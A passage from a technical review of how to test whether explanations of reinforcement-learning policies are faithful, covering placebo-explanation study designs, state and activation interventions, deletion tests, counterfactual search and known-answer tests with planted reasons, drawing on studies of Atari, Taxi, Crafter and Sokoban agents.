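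Stand-ins for human participants are probably most useful for discarding weak explanations before a study with people, but only if they rank explanations roughly as people do. Researchers can check this using existing studies. Towers and colleagues, for example, published their agents, explanations and survey answers. If a language model given the same questions ranked the saliency maps first, it would be a poor substitute for the study's 100 participants.

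### A proposed test with placebo explanations

None of the studies above tests whether people predict a policy better with its own explanation than with an equally convincing one that belongs to a different policy. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. The design below is a proposal for doing the same with explanations:

1. Train two policies, A and B, that perform about equally well and usually act alike, but respond to different things. For the soldier, A might respond to how far away the villager is, and B to skeletons near the villager.
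2. Explain both policies with the same method and the same settings. Ask people who take no further part to rate the explanations, and keep only pairs that they find equally convincing.
3. Collect test states in which A and B take different actions, such as a distant villager with no skeleton nearby. Leave these states out of the explanations.
4. Show all participants the same recordings of A. Then give a random third of them no explanation, a third A's explanation, and a third B's explanation with A's name on it.
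5. Ask everyone to predict A's action in the test states, and to rate their confidence and satisfaction.

The researchers only need to know that policies A and B act differently in the test states, not why. If A's explanation is faithful and people can understand it, they should predict A's actions better with it than without it. People given B's explanation should do worse than those given A's, and perhaps worse than those given none, because it leads them to predict B's actions. If both explanations help equally, the benefit comes from something other than information about A, perhaps from thinking harder about each state. If participants also rate both equally satisfying, researchers can't use those ratings to distinguish a policy's own explanation from another policy's.

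This design could catch an unfaithful explanation that passes the usual checks. Suppose the method explains A with a tree like the earlier one, which splits on skeletons near the villager. The tree gives the wrong action in the test states, so people who follow it would do about as badly as the placebo group. With a surrogate like this tree, researchers could find the errors without participants by running it on the test states. The design is more valuable for saliency maps and nearest neighbours, because a person has to turn them into a prediction.

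The study would not have to be very large. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with A's explanation and 45% with B's. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 170 independent answers per group. But answers from the same person are not independent. If each person gives ten answers with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 323. That is 33 people per group, or about 100 in total, as many as in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

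If A's explanation doesn't help, the researchers need to find out whether it is unfaithful or just hard to read. They can ask participants which action the explanation implies, much as Qian and Zhao did with their tree. The explanation is unfaithful if participants agree on an action but A takes a different one, and it is too unclear to use if they can't agree.

Participants in the placebo group receive false information, so the researchers would need ethical approval and have to tell them afterwards. A good result would show only that the explanation separates A from B. The explanation could still name a wrong factor that happens to distinguish the two in the test states, so researchers should repeat the test with several versions of B, each responding to a different plausible factor.

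## Interventions: changing the state and watching the action

If two possible reasons for an action always occur together in a recording, no analysis of the recording can separate them. An intervention is a deliberate change to the state, the input or the network's internals. It lets researchers present one reason without the other and see what the policy does.

### How an edit separates two reasons

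In the earlier example, the soldier's policy steps towards the villager whenever the villager is more than three tiles away, but the tree that explains it splits on skeletons near the villager. Assume that no skeleton is next to the soldier, and that the soldier heads for the bridge when the villager is close. There are then four situations:

| Villager | Skeleton near villager | Tree's output | Policy's action | In the recording |
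|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tiles away | Yes | To the villager | To the villager | Often |
| 2 tiles away | No | To the bridge | To the bridge | Often |
| 6 tiles away | No | To the bridge | To the villager | Almost never |
| 2 tiles away | Yes | To the villager | To the bridge | Almost never |

Researchers who control the game can turn the first situation into the third by deleting the skeleton. The soldier keeps walking towards the villager, so the tree gives the wrong reason for that step.

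If an edit turns state s into s′, its effect on action a is

effect = π(a|s′) − π(a|s).

If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, it is enough to check whether the edit changes the action. The share of states in which the action changes measures how often the edited factor decides it. For example, if deleting distant skeletons changes the action in 2 of 200 states, those skeletons decide the action in 1% of them.

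An unchanged action doesn't always mean that the factor is irrelevant. The other soldier from earlier steps north if the villager is far away to the north or if the soldier is hurt and safety lies north. When both conditions hold, neither healing the soldier nor moving the villager closer changes the action, so a researcher who tried one edit at a time would conclude that neither factor matters. Making both edits together does change the action, but testing every combination of ten candidate factors would take 1,023 tests.

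### The form of a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for turning a saliency map into a claim that an experiment could refute:

[concepts X] are salient ⇒ the agent has learned [representation R], resulting in [behaviour B].

For the soldier, X might be the villager and the skeleton, R "a skeleton is threatening the villager", and B "the soldier steps towards the villager". The researchers edit X, record B, and use R to predict whether the edit should change B. Shifting the soldier, the villager and the skeleton two tiles east together leaves the villager under threat, so the behaviour should stay the same. Moving the skeleton to the far side of the map removes the threat, so the behaviour should change.

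In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One of the untestable claims that Atrey and colleagues found is that an agent playing the game noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. The claim is untestable because nobody has specified what the agent would have done differently if it had recognized the diver.

They also distinguish three kinds of change to a game:

- A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game, such as a blur over part of the screen. Most saliency methods work by distortion.
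- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept in the claim, such as a mirror image of the whole scene.
- A fat-hand intervention also changes something else that matters, as when moving the player to a new position changes its distance from every enemy.

To test a claim about villagers and skeletons, one would want semantics-preserving interventions, along with others that deliberately change only the concept in question.

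### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. These papers made 46 claims, all about Atari games, and always interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 of the claims, they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with any further experiment.

One group thought their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized routes, so they added a pellet right beside a route from training. The agent went past without eating it. The same group turned a formation of aliens upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from its usual place and failed to clear them. Another group suspected that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not collisions.

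Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set every part of the game's state. The game's own code draws the screen from that state, so the images have no blurs or grey patches. The agents were convolutional networks trained by a standard method called A2C.

**The Breakout tunnel.** In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A tunnel is a gap through the wall that lets the ball reach the top rows. People often cite aiming at tunnels as clever behaviour that an agent learned by itself, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. If the agent recognizes tunnels, the map should highlight them similarly wherever they are. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right.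 Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location, not just its presence.

Atrey and colleagues take this to mean that the agent does not aim at every tunnel. But they measured saliency, not where the paddle went, so the agent might aim at tunnels on the left even if the saliency map doesn't show it. The experiment shows only that the map is not a reliable sign that the agent seeks tunnels.

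**The Amidar score.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent might use the score to keep track of where it was on its route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
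- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 time steps. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, so the agent does respond to the score. But the saliency of the score hardly differed from that in a normal game. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although its table gives tiny p-values for three of the four. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it looked much the same whether the score was helping the agent or causing it to die early.

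**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. The researchers measured this over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves. For maps made by blurring parts of the screen, the correlations between distance and saliency were:

| Enemy | In ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
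|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close. When the researchers set the distance, this relationship remained statistically detectable only for the first enemy. Most of the correlation probably came from something else that varies with distance, perhaps the part of the maze where close encounters happen. For maps made by masking objects, the correlations were inconsistent even in ordinary play and close to zero after the intervention.

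These studies cover two games and one type of agent. Two of them record only how the saliency map changed, and the third also records total reward, which is a coarse summary of behaviour. Recording the agent's next action in each edited state would have been more direct. The studies are strong evidence against inferring an agent's reasons from saliency maps, but we learn much less from them about what these agents were doing. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions would work badly on agents with memory, because their responses can depend on earlier edits.

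### Deletion tests

Deletion tests are the most common kind of intervention in the field, because they work with any explanation that ranks parts of the input. For one action in one state, the steps are:

1. Rank the pixels by the importance that the saliency map gives them.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a filler, such as black or a blur.
3. Run the policy on the altered screen and record the probability of the original action.
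4. Remove more pixels and repeat until nothing is left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed.

If the pixels that the map ranks highest are the ones that most affect the action, the curve should drop quickly. Suppose the soldier steps north with probability 0.85, and removing the top-ranked 5% of pixels lowers this to 0.40, while removing a random 5% lowers it only to 0.80. The top-ranked pixels then seem to affect the action far more than most.

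In their survey, Cheng and colleagues describe a complementary test that removes everything the explanation marks as unimportant and checks that little changes. The two tests catch different mistakes. A map that highlights the whole screen passes the deletion test but doesn't show which parts matter. If there are two sufficient reasons for an action, a map that highlights only one of them passes the complementary test but may fail the deletion test, because the other reason is still on the screen.

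Some researchers measure the change in the agent's total reward instead of its action. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, do this for explanations that name the critical time steps in an episode. They find the stretch of l steps that the explanation ranks highest in an episode of L steps, let the agent play up to that point, make it act at random during the stretch, and then let it play on as usual. If the reward changes by d on average and could have changed by at most d_max,

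fidelity score = log(d ÷ d_max) − log(l ÷ L).

If random actions in 10% of the steps cause half of the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = log 5, or about 1.6. If they cause 10% of the largest possible change, the score is 0.

This test has the advantage of leaving the screen unaltered, but it changes the action and measures the reward, so it shows only how much the action mattered. When a skeleton stands next to the soldier, acting at random lowers the reward, so the test will correctly mark that moment as critical. It won't show whether the soldier attacks because of the skeleton, because it is cornered, or because it always attacks on that tile. To learn why a policy took an action, one has to change a possible reason and see whether the action changes.

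Deletion scores, like the scores that researchers use for tuning, can favour methods that resemble the test. The method in *RICE* finds critical steps by training a second network to replace as many actions as it can with random ones without losing reward, and the fidelity score also replaces actions with random ones. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* avoided deletion scores because they are too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps.

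### Inputs unlike anything the policy has met

The main objection to deletion tests is that a screen with a blacked-out patch is unlike any screen from training. If the policy's output changes, the cause may be the missing villager or the patch itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a model extrapolates on such inputs, and that this extrapolation can account for all of an explanation's apparent success. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that the output on strange inputs depends partly on accidents such as the network's random starting weights, so an explanation based on that output reflects those accidents as well as what the network learned.

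*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes an earlier method that replaced a patch of an image's background with random values. The classifier's confidence fell because the altered image looked unnatural, even though the background had not been important. The same problem occurs with tables of data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that randomly shuffling one column can produce retired children and people who left high school before they were born.

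In the soldier example, suppose we cover empty grass with a black patch of the same size and shape as the one over the villager, and the probability of stepping north falls from 0.85 to 0.45. Covering the villager lowered it to 0.40, so nearly all of that drop came from the patch itself. The earlier comparison with random pixels didn't reveal this because scattered black dots disturb the policy much less than a solid block does. Every deletion test should include a control patch like this, which takes almost no extra work.

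Researchers have also tried to make the altered inputs less strange. *Poly-CAM* (2022) fills the gaps with a blurred version of the image, as most earlier work did. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing features and found that some produce stranger inputs than others. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) recommends adding similarly altered images to the training data, so that they are not new to the network. This is sensible for comparing explanation methods but less useful for explaining an existing policy, because retraining produces a new policy whose reasons may differ.

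Another option is to replace a feature with a realistic value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes drawing this value from the feature's distribution given all the other features. For images, this usually requires a generative model. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), for example, uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic pictures from noise, to remove the unnatural traces that an alteration leaves. The drawback, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, is that this adds a second model that also has to be checked.

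The more closely an edit respects the correlations in the data, the less it can separate correlated reasons, which was the point of intervening. In the two-cue example, the cues agree in 98% of states. If we redraw cue B realistically, given cue A, the new value will nearly always agree with A, so it will differ from the old value in only about 4% of states. Even a policy that depended entirely on B would change its action only in those states, and we might conclude that B barely matters.

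Editing the state of the game avoids much of this problem. If researchers delete the skeleton in the simulator, the game draws ordinary grass in its place, so the screen is one the game could produce. The combination of objects may still never come up in play. For example, an Amidar score that counts down from 3,000 appears in the normal typeface, but no agent sees one in training. The unfamiliar score, rather than the loss of useful information, may have caused some of the early deaths in that experiment.

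Researchers can usually avoid creating an impossible picture, but they can't always avoid an unusual situation. When two reasons nearly always go together, any state that separates them is rare. Researchers can still separate them in several ways, such as deleting the skeleton, moving it, or leaving it in place and bringing the villager closer. If the soldier's action follows the villager's distance every time, the strangeness of any one edit is unlikely to explain the pattern.

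### Searching for the smallest change

In all these tests, somebody has to think of the right edit. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, replace guesswork with an exhaustive search. Their method needs a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and a state described by a short list of factors. The distance between two states is the total difference in the numerical factors, such as row and column, plus one for every other factor that differs. The search works outwards from the present state:

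1. Run the policy on every state one step away, meaning that one number differs by 1 or one other factor has a different value.
2. If the action is the same, add that state to the "robustness region" and examine its neighbours next.
3. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.
4. Stop when there are no states left to examine.

The closest counterfactuals are the smallest changes that flip the action. The search always finds them, because every earlier state on a shortest path to one is closer to the start than any counterfactual, so it still has the original action and the search passes through it. Every result comes from the policy itself rather than a fitted surrogate, so surrogate fidelity is not a concern.

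Elashkin and Grumberg tested it on Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, which gives 500 states. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and the trained policy picks the passenger up. The robustness region contains three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changes the action. One would hope for this result, because whether the taxi can pick up the passenger depends only on their locations.

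There are four possible destinations, however, so the policy must take a different action for one of them. That is probably the destination where the passenger is already standing, which an ordinary trip would not include. Only 404 of the 500 states are reachable in play, and Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the search includes the others. A reader who saw only the list of smallest changes might conclude that the policy considers the destination when picking up a passenger.

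In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. The fully trained policy does so, and its region has 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly drives north, and its region contains only the state itself, so any single change alters the action. A small region is sometimes appropriate, since picking up a passenger should depend on exact positions. In an empty room where an agent has to reach a goal, though, the search found a state whose region had only two states. The agent moves forward there but would turn if it stood one cell higher. Neither the agent's total reward nor a video of it succeeding would show how close it was to acting differently.

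Exact search is infeasible for large regions because it runs the policy once for every state in the region and on its border. Ten characters on a map of 400 tiles can stand in about 10²⁶ arrangements. Elashkin and Grumberg therefore offer a shorter version that stops at the first distance where some action flips. It still finds all the smallest changes, but the number of states it must check depends on how far away those changes are. With 20 numerical factors, there are about 11,500 states within three steps, 6.8 million within six and more than four billion within ten. If the factors are pixels, an 84-by-84 screen has roughly 100 million variants within two steps, and a change as small as making one pixel two shades lighter explains nothing. Exact search therefore suits small worlds with a few meaningful factors, or decisions that a small change would flip.

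The results also depend on how the user describes the state. If the user records the soldier's health as a number from 1 to 100, "badly hurt" is dozens of steps away from "healthy", but if the only values are "hurt" and "not hurt", the two are one step apart and health could appear among the smallest changes. Researchers should therefore vary the choice of factors as they would any other setting of the explanation method.

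### Testing written explanations

Explanations in plain language are harder to test because it is not obvious what to edit. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, have a language model work this out. Their method, called FAX, starts with a language model that consults several explanation tools, such as SHAP, and drafts an answer to a user's question about a policy. FAX then checks the draft:

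1. Split it into separate claims, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron".
2. Note the evidence for each claim, and mark those that rest on unreliable tools or on the language model's general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, plan up to three tests, such as removing the iron from the state.
4. Run the policy on the edited states. Label the claim "refuted" if the action doesn't change as predicted, "corroborated" if it does, and "inconclusive" if the test fails or is ambiguous.
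5. Rewrite the answer, leaving out refuted claims and either leaving out the inconclusive ones or marking them as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to measure whether this helps. It uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and three policies that they trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Knowing how people usually play Crafter is not enough to explain any of these policies. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question.

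The scoring also uses edited states. A language model derives five predictions from the finished explanation, each specifying an edit to the state and the action the policy should then take. The benchmark makes the edits and runs the policy. The score is the share of predictions that come true, so the language model does not judge the results. A language model also rated how informative and fluent each explanation was.

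| Explanation | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the check | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with a general self-review instead of the check | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Running the policy on edited states more than doubled the score, while asking the language model to reconsider its own draft did not improve it. Without this check, explanations were just as fluent and informative but mostly led to wrong predictions. When Kim and colleagues compared versions that started from identical drafts, FAX scored higher than self-review in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

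The score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. Kim and colleagues warn that each explanation gets its own tests, so one that makes a few easy claims gets easy tests. FAX may benefit from this more than other methods. It checks claims by editing states, and the benchmark scores explanations the same way, so an explanation that reports the results of FAX's own tests already contains predictions the evaluator can use. Testing every explanation on the same fixed set of edited states would be fairer, and Kim and colleagues suggest adding one. They also had no control that ran the policy as often without targeting specific claims, and they did not test whether FAX's explanations help people predict the policy better.

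Their results on more familiar data illustrate why the policies had to be unusual. On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5, the language model without any tools scored 0.74. It presumably predicted the classifier's behaviour from general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers, the model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in the paper's text. FAX's score stayed at about 0.7.

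A "refuted" label can also be wrong. If the agent had two sufficient reasons for making the pickaxe, removing the iron would not change its action, and FAX would delete a true claim.

### Changing the network's activations

Editing the state shows which inputs the action depends on, but not how the network computes the action from them. In Atrey and colleagues' template, these edits test the link between the input feature X and the behavior B, but the learned representation R still has to be inferred. Testing R directly requires changing the network's activations while keeping the input the same.

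Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used interventions to find out whether an agent plans ahead. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so good play seems to require planning. But the agent is a network with memory that learned by trial and error, with no built-in planner, and its good play might come from a large collection of rules of thumb.

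The researchers first looked for a plan in the activations. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for each square of the grid. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the puzzle. Together, their outputs for all the squares look like a plan, with arrows leading from boxes to targets. The plan became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

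A successful probe isn't proof that the network uses the plan. The information might be present in the activations without affecting the agent's moves, just as the score display might be on the screen without mattering. To test this, Bush and colleagues tried to change the plan. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each of its possible answers, such as "from the left" or "never". Adding the weights for an answer to the activations at a square should make the network represent that answer there:

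new activations at the square = old activations + weights for the chosen answer.

The experiment used puzzles that the agent could solve by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The intervention added a trained probe's weights to the agent's internal state, using the weights for "never" at squares on the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The control used weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. There were 200 puzzles of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

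| Layer | Agent takes the long route | Same, random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent took the long route because the researchers had changed the part of its internal state that they had already identified as its plan. The puzzle on the screen stayed the same, and the short route was still open. Editing the input could not have shown that this internal plan affects the agent's route. If a wall blocked the short route, the agent would take the long one, but so would an agent that had no plan and simply avoided walls.

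The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied between the five random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the right squares is apparently sometimes enough to stop the agent from taking the short route, whatever one adds. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random weights almost never worked there.

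Altered activations can also be unlike anything the network normally produces. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* argues that this is unavoidable inside a network, because the parts depend on each other so closely that changing any one of them produces a combination that no input would. The paper suggests asking instead whether a change only deletes information or also gives the rest of the network false information, which it calls spoofing. The Sokoban researchers spoofed the agent deliberately, and it solved the puzzle by the route they had chosen. An agent that had merely broken down would have wandered about or got its boxes stuck.

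This kind of test requires more than the others. The researchers needed full access to the network, a good guess about what it might represent, and an architecture in which each square of the puzzle has its own place in the activations. They tested only for a plan made of two particular concepts, so the network may also use others.

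## Known-answer tests: policies whose reasons were planted

An intervention can show that a policy responds to a factor, but it doesn't produce a complete list of the policy's reasons. Researchers can get such a list by choosing the reasons themselves and training a policy to act on them. They can then apply an explanation method to the policy and check whether the method finds the planted reasons.

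### Running the test

A known-answer test has five steps:

1. Choose a reason, such as "the soldier steps north when it is hurt", and train a policy to act on it. Train a control policy in the same way but without this reason.
2. Edit the state to confirm that the policy really uses the planted reason.
3. Give the policy to someone who doesn't know the reason. They apply the explanation method and choose its settings as they would for any other policy.
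4. Compare the factors that the explanation names with the planted ones.
5. Repeat this for many policies with different reasons, and count how often the method succeeds.

The second step is necessary because training doesn't always give a policy the intended reason, as happened in CoinRun. In the last step, the sample size is the number of policies, because even a thousand explanations of one policy test only one planted reason.

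Explanations often name some of the right factors and some wrong ones. The usual score for this is F1, which combines precision (the share of named factors that are planted) and recall (the share of planted factors that the explanation names):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a policy depends on the soldier's health and the direction of safety, and an explanation names health, the nearest skeleton and the score counter. The explanation's precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2, and its F1 is 0.4. Like fidelity, F1 should be compared with a trivial baseline. If four of ten factors are planted, an explanation that names all ten has an F1 of 0.57.

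### Checking the rule that picks the settings

The same planted policies can show whether a selection rule, such as choosing the lowest held-out error, picks settings that reveal the right reasons. In an example with invented numbers, we train 40 soldiers with different planted reasons and explain each one with nearest neighbours, using five values of k, the number of neighbours. People who don't know the planted reason look at each display and pick a reason from a list.

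| k | Policies for which this k has the lowest held-out error | Policies whose reason people identify at this k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 of 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 31 of 40 |
| 5 | 7 | 29 of 40 |
| 15 | 21 | 16 of 40 |
| 25 | 8 | 13 of 40 |

Suppose people identify the reason for 18 of the 40 policies when the rule chooses k for each one, and for 31, or 13 more, when k = 3 throughout. Suppose also that they identify the reason only with k = 3 for 15 policies, and only with the rule's choice for 2. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good ways of choosing k would give a split at least this uneven about twice in a thousand tries.

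We picked k = 3 after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. A fairer test would find the best k on 20 of the policies and compare it with the rule on the other 20. If k = 3 still does better, that is a reason to prefer it for similar policies, whether or not anyone likes its displays.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) applied this kind of check to a rule for choosing between explanation methods. Its faithfulness score was higher for a smoothed version of integrated gradients than for the plain version. The smoothed version also did better on an image classifier with a planted false association, consistent with the score. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of planted reason, in a classifier rather than a policy. None of the studies below runs the full check on the settings of a method for explaining policies.

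### Hint pixels

In an early known-answer test, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents to imitate an expert agent at Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every screen. For some agents, the hint encoded the expert's most probable action, so they could play well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. The control agents saw random hints. Both kinds of agent scored at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

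Their saliency maps came from blurring one small area of the screen at a time:

saliency = ½ × ‖π_u(original screen) − π_u(blurred screen)‖²,

where π_u is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the actions before converting them to probabilities. In all three games, the maps clearly separated the agents that read the hint from the controls. The maps also helped people. Of 31 students who watched two Breakout agents, 35.5% thought that the control agent had the more robust strategy. This rose to 58.1% once they had seen the saliency maps.

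This was an easy test, though. The hint was far from everything else on the screen, the researchers knew where to look, and they judged the maps by eye. They also used only one blur width, so we don't know whether another would have missed the hint. Passing this test gives little support to the more ambitious explanations in the same paper. For instance, a map of an ordinary Pong agent showed it attending to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball, and Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and its opponent. A method that can find a hint may well be right about the paddle, but the hint test gives no evidence about why an agent would attend to it.

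### Planted bugs in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers. In the one closest to a planted reason, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown skies and forests with no animals, the network still gave the associated label 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

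The researchers used structural similarity to compare maps from 15 saliency methods with two versions of the right answer. The first version marks the whole background and none of the animal. The second gives more weight to the parts of the background that the method highlights when the animal is absent. The choice of version changed which methods looked best. With the first, integrated gradients had the highest score (0.70), and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, had one of the lowest (0.075). With the second, VarGrad had the highest score (0.98). The researchers knew that the network used the background, but not exactly what a correct map should look like, which makes a map harder to grade than a list of factors.

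As another bug, they flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the maps for these images from a network trained on the wrong labels with those from a network trained on the right ones. The maps looked much the same, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, so they would be little help in finding mislabelled images. They could still be faithful, because a network may use the same part of a bird whether its training label was "bird" or "dog". A planted bug can test whether an explanation is faithful only if the bug changes the policy's reasons in a known way.

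Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. Depending on the type of map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a normal model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the models with other bugs more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

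All of these tests are easier for someone who already suspects the planted factor. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations have often exposed false associations that researchers suspected or knew about beforehand, but they seem less effective at exposing unexpected ones. So whoever reads the explanations in a known-answer test shouldn't know what the researchers planted.

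### The microprocessor study

Researchers can also test a method on a complex machine that engineers already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests methods for studying brains on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, and a simulator could calculate the voltage on every wire while the chip ran a game. The paper treats three games as the chip's "behaviours".

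The methods included disabling parts of the chip to see what stopped working, and reducing its activity to a few main patterns. Jonas and Kording found that many such approaches, "when used naïvely", did not lead to a meaningful understanding of the processor. The simulator recorded everything, so missing data can't explain the failure. The methods might still work better on brains, which nobody designed as a processor. But a neuroscientist who gets a sensible-looking result from one of them now has to explain why it should be trusted when similar results about the chip were misleading.

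### A fully known games console

Gradient-based explanations don't work on an ordinary processor because its values are discrete bits, which have no gradients. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console in software that allows gradients. They know the console's mechanism exactly: the program on the cartridge, the 128 bytes of memory, the processor's registers, and the video chip's rules for drawing each pixel.

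To check their work, they wrote two versions in different programming languages and compared both with XITARI, the emulator that DeepMind released with its early Atari agents. For each of 64 games, they sent a fixed series of joystick commands and compared all 128 bytes of memory and all 210 × 160 pixels on every frame. Both versions matched XITARI exactly in all 64 games. For one game, they first had to fix a fault in XITARI, which was filling part of the cartridge's memory with different random values on each run.

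To allow gradients, they write each memory read as a sum over all addresses. If r_i is the value stored at address i, then

value read from address a = Σ_i [i = a] × r_i,

where [i = a] is 1 if i equals a and 0 otherwise. The result is the same as that of an ordinary read, but its gradient is now 1 for the byte at address a and 0 for every other byte. Someone can therefore ask which byte of the game's program accounts for a given pixel. For yes-or-no decisions in the program, the software uses the exact result when it runs the game and the slope of a smoothed version when it calculates gradients. The game is exact, and the gradients are approximations.

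In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's column on the screen is a whole number, so the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect. When Maier and colleagues smoothed the cannon's position, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. The reverse calculation, which traced a rightward move of the cannon back to the joystick, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down. The example shows that knowing the mechanism can help expose a false explanation. It doesn't show whether any method could find the right explanation without that knowledge, because Maier and colleagues used it to decide where to add the smoothing.

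Maier and colleagues say they have not yet built a benchmark, ranked any explanation methods or studied a trained agent. If a trained agent plays on this console, we know exactly how its joystick commands change the screen, but its network is still as hard to interpret. The console would make edits to the game state more precise and show which object each pixel belongs to. A known-answer test of a policy would still require planting a reason in the agent.

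### Repairing a broken agent

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to test explanations by whether they help someone repair an agent. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, is so far a design without results. It would work as follows:

1. Plant a malfunction in an agent's training code or environment.
2. Give the broken agent to a language model that can write and run code, along with one explanation method.
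3. Let the language model use the method as often as it likes within a fixed budget, then change the code and retrain the agent.
4. Measure the repaired agent's performance in a separate copy of the environment that the language model can't alter.

If P is the agent's performance, then

repair score = (P after repair − P broken) ÷ (P without the malfunction − P broken),

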